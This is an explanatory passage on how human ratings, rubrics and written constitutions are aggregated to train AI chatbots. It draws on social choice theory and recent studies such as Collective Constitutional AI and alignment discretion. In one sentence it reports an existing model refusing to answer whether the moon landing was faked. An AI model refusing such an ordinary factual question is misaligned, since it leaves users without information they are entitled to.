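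### When the general standard overrides the cases

In practice, a reward model cannot give every answer its own score. It calculates scores from features of the answers, which lets it score answers nobody has rated but can also make its scores contradict even a unanimous judgment.

Suppose a very crude reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length by some number. Raters compare answers of 100, 200, 300 and 310 words. They all prefer the longer answer in every pair except one, where they prefer the 300-word answer to the 310-word one because the latter repeats itself. The best fit gives higher scores to longer answers, because that explains five of the six comparisons. It therefore ranks the repetitive answer first, although every rater preferred the 300-word one. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that fitting methods of this kind can fail in the same way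 when a score is a weighted sum of several features, and later work extends it to richer models. A real reward model uses far more information than length, so these results show only that such failures are possible.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. If half the raters prefer A and half prefer B, they may all be nearly indifferent, or each half may strongly object to the other's choice. In the second case, a compromise would be worth looking for, but a single comparison from each person gives the same result in both cases. Under some assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart, but developers have to record which choices came from the same person.

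### Criteria and overall verdicts

Developers can ask raters to compare answers on separate criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of asking which answer is better overall. The two methods can produce different winners, as the Ostrogorski table from the section on packages shows. As an illustration, the table's five voters can be read as raters, its three issues as criteria, and its two parties as answers X and Y. Each rater prefers the answer they judge better on most criteria.

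| | More accurate | Clearer | More polite | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| Rater 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Rater 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| Rater 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Rater 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y (3–2) | Y (3–2) | Y (3–2) | X (3–2) |

As with the parties, a developer has to choose between two ways of counting. Asking for overall choices will train the chatbot towards X, while taking a majority on each criterion will train it towards Y.

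The conflict disappears if the developer averages instead of taking majorities. Y wins nine of the fifteen entries, or 60 per cent, whether the developer averages across raters or criteria first. The order can matter only if some step is not a plain average, such as a majority vote, a median or a pass mark. But averaging weights the criteria the same way for every rater. If Rater 4 cared only about accuracy, the average would still count her views on politeness.

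Recent systems often use a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. With w for a criterion's weight and s equal to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not,

reward = (the sum of w × s over all criteria) / (the sum of the positive weights).

Negative weights penalise faults. Rewards below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. A chatbot trained on such a reward can make up for missing something vital by meeting many easy criteria. Suppose a medical answer gets 3 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of six minor criteria it meets. An answer that meets all six but lacks the warning scores 6/9, while one that gives the warning and meets two of the six scores only 5/9. One remedy is to combine several criteria into a single item, which counts only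 if the answer meets them all.

That remedy can bring back the discursive dilemma if several people do the rating. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot should give an answer if and only if it is both safe and helpful. Three evaluators split as the judges did in the contract case, so one majority finds the answer safe and another finds it helpful, but a majority opposes giving it. Unlike the result in the five raters' table, this is a real contradiction. If an unsafe answer would do more harm than a missing one, the developer has a reason to count the evaluators' overall verdicts and withhold the answer.

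### Whether the order matters in practice

In much of this recent work, people write criteria or supply some examples, and a language model now scores most of the answers. Developers still have to choose the order in which to combine the scores. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model scores each answer three times, and the system takes the median score for each criterion before adding the medians. Suppose the three runs give 1, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 1, then 0, 1, 1 on three equally weighted criteria. The median for every criterion is 1, so the total is 3, although each run totals only 2.

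It is less clear how often such differences affect training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, and varied only how the system weighted and grouped the criteria. No method gave consistently better results. However, the experiment did not test whether it is better to combine ratings across raters or across criteria first, which still seems to be an open question for human ratings.

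Ratings on different criteria often rise and fall together, which is one reason to expect few clashes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used a language model to rate about 6.2 million answers on four aspects, and took the average as the final score. The correlations between aspects ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so the four ratings contained little more information than one. As with the premises in the discursive dilemma, strong correlation makes conflict between the parts and the whole less likely. It could also mean that the model rated its general impression of each answer instead of judging the four aspects separately.

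Human raters agree much more on some criteria than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how closely one rater's scores followed those of the others in HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people rated on five attributes. Agreement was 0.62 for helpfulness but only 0.26 for coherence. If a developer weights the two attributes equally, much of what the coherence ratings add is one person's opinion.

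Criteria with equal weights may not influence the total score equally. Suppose a model judge gives 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to those that don't, but gives 0.6 and 0.4 for a second criterion. Meeting the first then raises the total four times as much as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the judge is right about which answers meet each criterion. A developer who has carefully chosen the weights should therefore also check how much meeting each criterion changes its score.

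The most direct evidence on overall verdicts comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys gave 1,539 scores using detailed rubrics and made 1,530 choices between pairs of answers. The ranking from pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. The choices also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

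This gap is large, but the rubric both split quality into criteria and made attorneys score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) helps to separate these effects because its panels of five people judged images on the same separate dimensions, both by comparing pairs and by rating single images. The average correlation between two annotators' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Comparison therefore seems to help even when the question is specific. The gain was much smaller than in the legal study, but the two studies used different measures and subjects, so the rest of the gap cannot be attributed simply to the use of criteria.

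Yang and colleagues also defined quality by the instructions they gave the model, and a lawyer might reasonably rank the results differently. Still, their result supports List's advice to rely on the questions people answer most accurately. For legal drafts, that seems to be the overall comparison. An overall choice doesn't show why an attorney preferred one draft, though, which makes the training harder to check. A developer could train on overall choices and collect ratings by criterion on a small sample to find out which qualities lead attorneys to prefer a draft.

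### Whether choices reveal values

Reward models would be more reliable if they learned the values behind people's choices and not just features that happened to accompany those choices. Suppose someone always picks doctors who explain treatment options, and all of these doctors are family physicians. An assistant could conclude either that the person wants explanations or that they want family physicians. Both conclusions fit every choice so far, but they lead to different recommendations when the person needs a surgeon.

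*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this pattern. The test shows a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user between two AI tools. The user always prefers the tool that combines one value with one superficial feature over the tool that combines a different value with the opposite feature. For example, the user always picks avoiding harm in a formal style over justice in an informal style. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the pairs are swapped, so that avoiding harm comes with the informal style and justice with the formal one. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value. Random guessing would give 0.5.

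The nine models scored 0.30 on average, so they followed the superficial feature 70 per cent of the time. Every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and giving the models 40 examples worked no better than giving them 5. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33. The rate also depended on the value, and was 0.51 when the user favoured tradition.

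More examples did not help, which is unsurprising because the value and the feature occurred together in all of them. The fortieth choice contained no more evidence than the fifth about which one mattered. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a prediction based on the value is not always more reasonable, since people sometimes choose by style. They also checked the materials with human participants, who predicted the intended choice in 91 per cent of trials but had been told which value the user held. Language models also did well when given this information, so the difficulty lies in inferring a value from choices. The check does not show how well people would do at that.

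The results apply more to chatbots that learn a user's preferences during a conversation than to reward models, because the nine models saw the choices in a prompt and were not trained on them. These models are also outdated, and current ones may score differently. But the underlying problem occurs with any model. If two explanations fit all the data equally well, something other than the data, such as the model's earlier training, has to determine the choice between them.

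Better questions can remove the ambiguity. The assistant would learn more from one choice between a formal tool that puts justice first and an informal one that avoids harm than from forty more choices of the old kind. Developers could look for features that always occur together in their data, such as accuracy and length, and ask raters about answers that have one without the other. They could also ask raters for reasons, although a stated reason may not be the actual one. *STONIC* (2026) urges similar caution in measuring the values of language models. A model may endorse an answer presented alone, choose a different one when two values conflict, and write something different from both, and averaging the three hides these differences.

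### The dispute over combining preferences

Conitzer and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model to mixed data already combines judgments in a way that is hard to see, so developers should use social choice theory to help them choose a method openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and developers combine the rankings with a stated voting rule before fitting a reward model. In another, developers model how individual raters judge answers, predict the ratings of a representative population, and combine these predictions. Conitzer and colleagues expect the result to be fairer, to miss fewer considerations, and to win wider acceptance.

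The theory can also help protect the ratings from tactical use, by taking their median instead of their average. Suppose three people think an answer deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5. If the person who thinks it deserves 3 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. The median stays at 6, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

Naming a rule lets others challenge the choice but does not justify it. In another of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each produce a different winner, so developers still need a reason for the rule they adopt.

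In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that "preference" covers different kinds of judgment, which no single rule should combine. A person may report what they would enjoy, what they think best after considering everyone affected, or whether an answer meets a certain standard, such as being harmless. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, counting their responses equally fairly measures enjoyment but does not show that the chatbot should reproduce the stories, and the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. If most raters fail to notice a slur against a small group, a majority vote will record the answer as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom such answers would hurt, partly because they are likely to know more about the harm.

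Much of this is compatible with the case for social choice. A veto and a weighted vote are both ways of combining judgments, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that some raters might deserve more weight than others. The deeper disagreement is about what the ratings are for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat them as evidence about standards that suit the chatbot's role, such as those of a good assistant, and think the people affected should agree on these standards. On that view, even a perfectly fair method of counting preferences could train the chatbot toward the wrong goal.

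They are right that developers should decide what to ask before choosing a rule for combining the answers. As with the professors and the residents earlier, better knowledge justifies extra weight on questions of fact but not on what people want. An instruction to "choose the better answer" mixes these questions, and no later calculation can separate them. Developers would do better to ask raters separately what they would like to receive and what they think would cause harm. They could then weight all raters equally on the first question and give more weight on the second to people with relevant knowledge, provided they say publicly who those people are and how they chose them.

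## Written principles in AI training

Developers can also ask people to write down a standard, instead of inferring one from their choices between answers. In AI training, a *constitution* is a written list of principles that a language model applies when it judges or revises answers. Ratings provide verdicts without the rule behind them, but with a constitution the rule is given and a person or model has to work out what "be respectful" means for a particular pair of answers.

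### From a principle to a verdict

Researchers at Anthropic introduced this method, called *constitutional AI*, in 2022. Conitzer and colleagues describe how it produces two kinds of training data:

1. A language model answers a prompt, receives a principle from the constitution, and revises its answer to fit the principle better. After several rounds with different principles, developers train the chatbot on the prompt and the final version.
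2. A feedback model reads a prompt, two answers and one or more principles, and picks the answer that fits better. Developers record the probability it gives to each answer and fit a reward model to these probabilities, much as they would to human choices.

The feedback model turns a general principle into a specific judgment when it picks an answer. If the principle is "choose the response that is most respectful", the model has to decide whether a blunt correction or a tactful evasion shows more respect, and the people who wrote the principle take no part in that decision. In the premise-based procedure, the premises that a group accepts entail the conclusion, whereas a principle like this one entails very little until the model has interpreted it.

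The way the model uses the principles is also an aggregation rule. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle for each judgment but sees every principle many times during training. Suppose a town's chatbot can either recommend a new road or give a balanced account of the arguments for and against it, and its constitution has three principles.

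| Principle | Probability that the feedback model picks the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Most helpful | 0.8 |
| Clearest | 0.6 |
| Most impartial | 0.1 |

If the model draws each principle equally often, the average is 0.5, so the training favours neither answer. Adding "most balanced" lowers the average to 0.4 if the feedback model treats it like "most impartial", and the training then favours the other answer over the recommendation. Repeating an idea gives it more weight, as it did when a clerk listed the same question twice.

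### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well models learn from general principles about what is good for humanity. According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), a constitution of a few such principles was enough to produce relatively harmless assistants, but specific principles gave developers finer control over behaviour.

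A general principle can work because the model has already learned some notion of what is good for humanity from its training text. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) raise two objections to this approach in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Nobody can inspect the values the model uses, or make sure that they are better than the average of its training data or free of that data's biases. Both objections apply even if the chatbot behaves well. Newer models can probably fill in more detail from a short principle than those of 2023 could, which makes a short constitution more practical but leaves more of the decision to the model.

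### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group in San Francisco, ran the first large trial of a constitution written by the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

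The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements and asked everyone to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as reporting crimes, 275 statements remained.

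To select from these, the researchers used a computer to sort the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, with about 65 per cent of them in the larger group. They then calculated each statement's *group-aware consensus*, which is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = (share of Group A who agree) × (share of Group B who agree).

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723. With invented figures, the rule works like this:

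| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Consensus | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.765 | yes |
| Statement 2 | 98% | 73% | 89% | 0.715 | no |

Statement 2 has slightly more support overall but loses because one group likes it much less. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose will govern everyone. Multiplying the groups' acceptance rates softens this only for a minority that the sorting has identified as a group. A statement that 5 per cent of each group rejected and everyone else accepted would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, well above the cut-off.

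The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic already used for its chatbot Claude. Every statement they kept had the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group. This happens to be more than two-thirds, so if everyone had voted on every statement, no three of those kept could have contradicted one another. But participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, and the guarantee does not hold when different people vote on different statements.

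Next, the researchers merged similar statements, which kept popular ideas from gaining weight through repetition, as "harmless" had by appearing six times in the existing constitution. They also reworded the statements as instructions for comparing answers, which may have altered what people had agreed to. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but a person who wants a chatbot to be polite may still prefer a frank answer to a more deferential one.

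Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with the existing one. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. People who compared the models' answers found no clear difference in helpfulness. They rated the existing model slightly more harmless, by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would be expected to win about 53 per cent of comparisons.

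Some differences in behaviour matched the constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists consider it real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model also more often declined to give opinions on political questions, which fits its constitution's emphasis on impartiality. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

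### When principles conflict or give no guidance

Buyl and colleagues measure how much a constitution leaves undecided, which they call *alignment discretion*. For every pair of answers, they ask which answer each principle favours, if either. There are three possible results:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
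- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

Only consensus settles the choice. In the other two cases, the person or model comparing the answers has to decide.

In one example from the data, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One answer offers to help fix the résumé, and the other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things listed on it. "Be helpful" favours the first answer and "prioritise the common good" favours the second. The human rater and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second answer, while another model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the first.

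Buyl and colleagues used the 21 statements that the public trial had started with as their principles. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured in two collections of human choices about safety, one from Anthropic with 2,354 test pairs and one from a group at Peking University with 16,422. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither answer. Each principle favoured neither answer in more than half of the pairs.

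These figures depend on the list of principles. The trial's organisers chose the starting statements to cover a range of opinions, so one puts the common good above individual preferences and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. A constitution that included only one of them would produce fewer conflicts. However, adding principles to reduce indifference can create new conflicts, and making principles more specific to reduce conflicts means they apply to fewer pairs.

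Even when the principles agreed, raters often chose the other answer. The table gives the share of such choices among pairs with a consensus.

| Who chose | Anthropic's data | Peking University's data |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on these raters' choices | 22–23% | 13–14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

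Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong for the human raters, because they were not working from this list and may have had good reasons that none of the 21 principles covers. GPT-4o's low figures don't show that it has better judgment, because the consensus came from GPT-4o's own judgments.

When principles conflict, a rater's choice shows which one the rater puts first. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, with principles in place of answers. To compare two raters, they rank the principles by weight for each rater and count the pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. On Anthropic's data, the two reward models differed from the human raters on 14 and 21 per cent of pairs, GPT-4o on 35 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet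 on 37 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 on 53 per cent.

The researchers also used the two reward models to train two small chatbots. Training brought the chatbots' rankings no closer to the human one, and they still differed from it on 44 and 71 per cent of pairs. However, the researchers tested the chatbots only by asking them to compare answers, and a chatbot may follow priorities when writing that it does not apply when judging.

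All these models are now old, and later ones may agree more closely with people or with one another. But if feedback models rank principles differently, two developers can adopt the same constitution and still train chatbots that resolve its conflicts in different ways. Publishing each feedback model's verdicts on a sample of conflicts would reveal differences that the constitution alone would not.

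### One word with several meanings

A single principle can also leave the choice open, because its terms may have more than one legitimate interpretation. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss such terms in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even a person who has settled on emotional harm will find borderline cases. *Ambiguity collapse* occurs when a language model settles on one interpretation, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to work out what the term should mean.

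Suppose 95 out of 100 people agree that a chatbot should not give harmful answers. Forty of them are thinking of physical harm, 30 of emotional distress and 25 of damage to someone's reputation. If the feedback model always takes "harmful" to mean physically harmful, the chatbot will follow a rule that 40 people had in mind, although 95 agreed to the wording.

Agreeing on an abstract formula can be valuable because it lets people postpone their disagreements, as with Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a model can break up a coalition by settling on one meaning for a term whose openness to interpretation had held the coalition together. In the example, the 55 people who meant something else by the term might have voted no if they had known how the model would read it.

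People often have to settle ambiguous terms. A judge deciding whether a statement is harmful must choose a reading of the word, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to do the same to be useful. They see three differences between a model and a human judge: one model can apply its reading to an enormous number of cases, users tend to treat its output as a final answer, and it usually lacks the procedures that let people see who decided, on what grounds, and how to appeal. The last difference matters most for a constitution, because the people who voted on it will probably never see the feedback model's verdicts.

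Their argument identifies a risk but does not measure it. They cite research showing that language models apply incompatible definitions of hate speech when they moderate content, so a constitution that bans hate speech could mean different things depending on which model applies it. A developer could measure the effect by writing out each reading of a disputed word, having the feedback model apply them one at a time, and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, the developer should ask the voters which reading they meant.

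### Adding verdicts to the rules

Courts make general rules more definite by deciding cases, and a constitution could include cases too. Chen and Zhang proposed such a method, *case law grounding*, in 2023. A *case repository* might list twenty medical requests under "do not give harmful answers", with a verdict on each. A model could then find the listed requests most similar to a new one and follow their verdicts.

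Someone has to decide who gives these verdicts and which cases count as similar. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the method requires developers to name the experts in advance, so it misses the knowledge of people nobody thought to ask. Similarity is hard to judge because a question about a child's dose of painkillers is worded like one about an adult's dose, but its stakes are similar to those of a question about a child's fever. If people vote on each case separately, their verdicts can also add up to a policy that they would all reject, as with the council's three marches.

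In OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025, about a thousand people ranked specific answers, and OpenAI used the results to change rules in its *Model Spec*, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. An advantage of this method is that participants judge actual answers and do not have to guess how a model will interpret a principle.

The weak point is turning rankings into rules, because several rules can fit the same rankings. Suppose participants prefer a chatbot that explains the results of a blood test but declines to identify a rash from a photograph. The company could conclude that chatbots should explain tests but not make diagnoses, that they should not rely on photographs, or that they should discuss only what a doctor has already examined. The participants did not choose between these rules, so whoever drafts the change chooses for them. As with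 the person who always picked family physicians, asking about new cases where the rules lead to different answers would help show which rule fits the participants' judgments.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues try to collect people's views on what a chatbot should pay attention to in a particular situation. Such a view is more specific than a principle but less specific than a verdict. They consider the principles from the public trial too vague to guide anyone. One of those principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

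The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages to a chatbot, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when choosing. The interview produced a *values card*, a short list of things to pay attention to. For example, a card might include helping the girl find people in her life with more experience. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

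GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which an invented person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of the stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the best values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly. In a common version,

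score of v = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum of score(u)/k(u) over all values u with an arrow to v),

where k(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose B and C each have an arrow to A, and A has one to D.

| Value | Arrows received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 |
| A | 2 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.41 |
| D | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 = 0.49 |

D wins with a single arrow because people judged it wiser than the value that had beaten the others. Klingefjord and colleagues hope this will let expertise rise to the top without anyone naming the experts. In the abortion case, the most common value among women who had considered an abortion was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top under PageRank as more participants' judgments came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

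The same feature gives a few arrows near the top great influence, but the arrows are based on little evidence. Five hundred people judging three stories each make 1,500 judgments, so the average arrow is based on at most 15.

The stories are a more serious problem because the researchers designed them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Some participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far GPT-4's stories can sway people. They could find out by showing half the participants a story in which the values change in the opposite direction. If a majority agrees with each story, the arrow is not evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

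It is also unclear how specific the cards are. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other two questions 38.3 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply to new situations. But a card that applies equally well to questions about abortion and unfinished homework cannot depend much on the details of either, which weakens the claim that cards give more precise guidance than principles.

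Eighty-nine per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, and participants rated the process higher than comparable groups rated voting on Polis. But the researchers had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), whose writers include all three from the earlier work, extends the criticism to any standard that consists of unstructured text, such as a constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. It argues that such texts mix values with slogans and need constant patching when vague principles fail in new situations. The paper compares these known faults with the hoped-for benefits of its own structured alternatives, which it describes as "still mostly theoretical".

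### Public votes on principles or on cases

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues in favour of written principles that the public can discuss a constitution more easily than a large collection of ratings. This is a strong argument, because people who have never compared two chatbot answers can still object to a sentence in a constitution. Principles also apply to requests that nobody foresaw.

However, votes on principles can make people seem to agree more than they do. Huang and colleagues measured division over a statement as

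1 − | share who agree − share who disagree |,

which is 0 if everyone takes the same side and 1 if the votes are evenly split. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5 to 12.5 per cent without abstentions. They conclude that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. But the American voters whom Prothro and Grigg interviewed were almost unanimous about democracy in general and divided about every specific application. To find out whether the same is true of chatbots, researchers would have to show participants pairs of answers on which their favourite principles conflict.

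Votes on cases reveal such disagreements, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, and they do not show which feature of an answer people were judging. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how to contribute, for example by comparing answers, assessing whole conversations or proposing principles. That would suit more people, but it would recreate the problem of the residents who wrote to the town in different amounts of detail, because a vote for a principle such as "be respectful" and a verdict on a particular answer do not entail each other.

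It seems better to use the two kinds of vote for different purposes. The public could vote on principles first, and a panel could then judge a sample of the pairs on which these principles conflict. At the rate of conflict Buyl and colleagues found, a sample of 1,000 pairs would give the panel a manageable 150 to 200 to decide. The developer could publish the panel's verdicts beside the principles and use them to test the feedback model. If the panel regularly rejected answers that all the principles favoured, the developer should send the principles back to the public for revision.

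A citizens' body could also choose between complete constitutions. Conitzer and colleagues recommend using research on selecting citizens' assemblies to choose a small group that can represent everyone an AI system affects. Such a group would have time to hear arguments and compare how chatbots trained on rival constitutions answer the same questions. It could decide on trade-offs that people voting on single principles never see.

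But a constitution combines many provisions, and there are usually too many possible combinations to vote on. Somebody therefore has to draw up a short list, and the members may have to choose between two texts that each contain something most of them dislike. They would need the right to amend these texts or send them back.

The choice of test questions matters as well. In the 2023 trial, people who compared the two models noticed little difference, although the models' constitutions shared only about half their ideas. Huang and colleagues had to write prompts about disputed topics and about the principles themselves to bring out the differences. A citizens' body would need such questions too. Whoever wrote them could make either constitution look bad, so the supporters of each should be able to submit their own.
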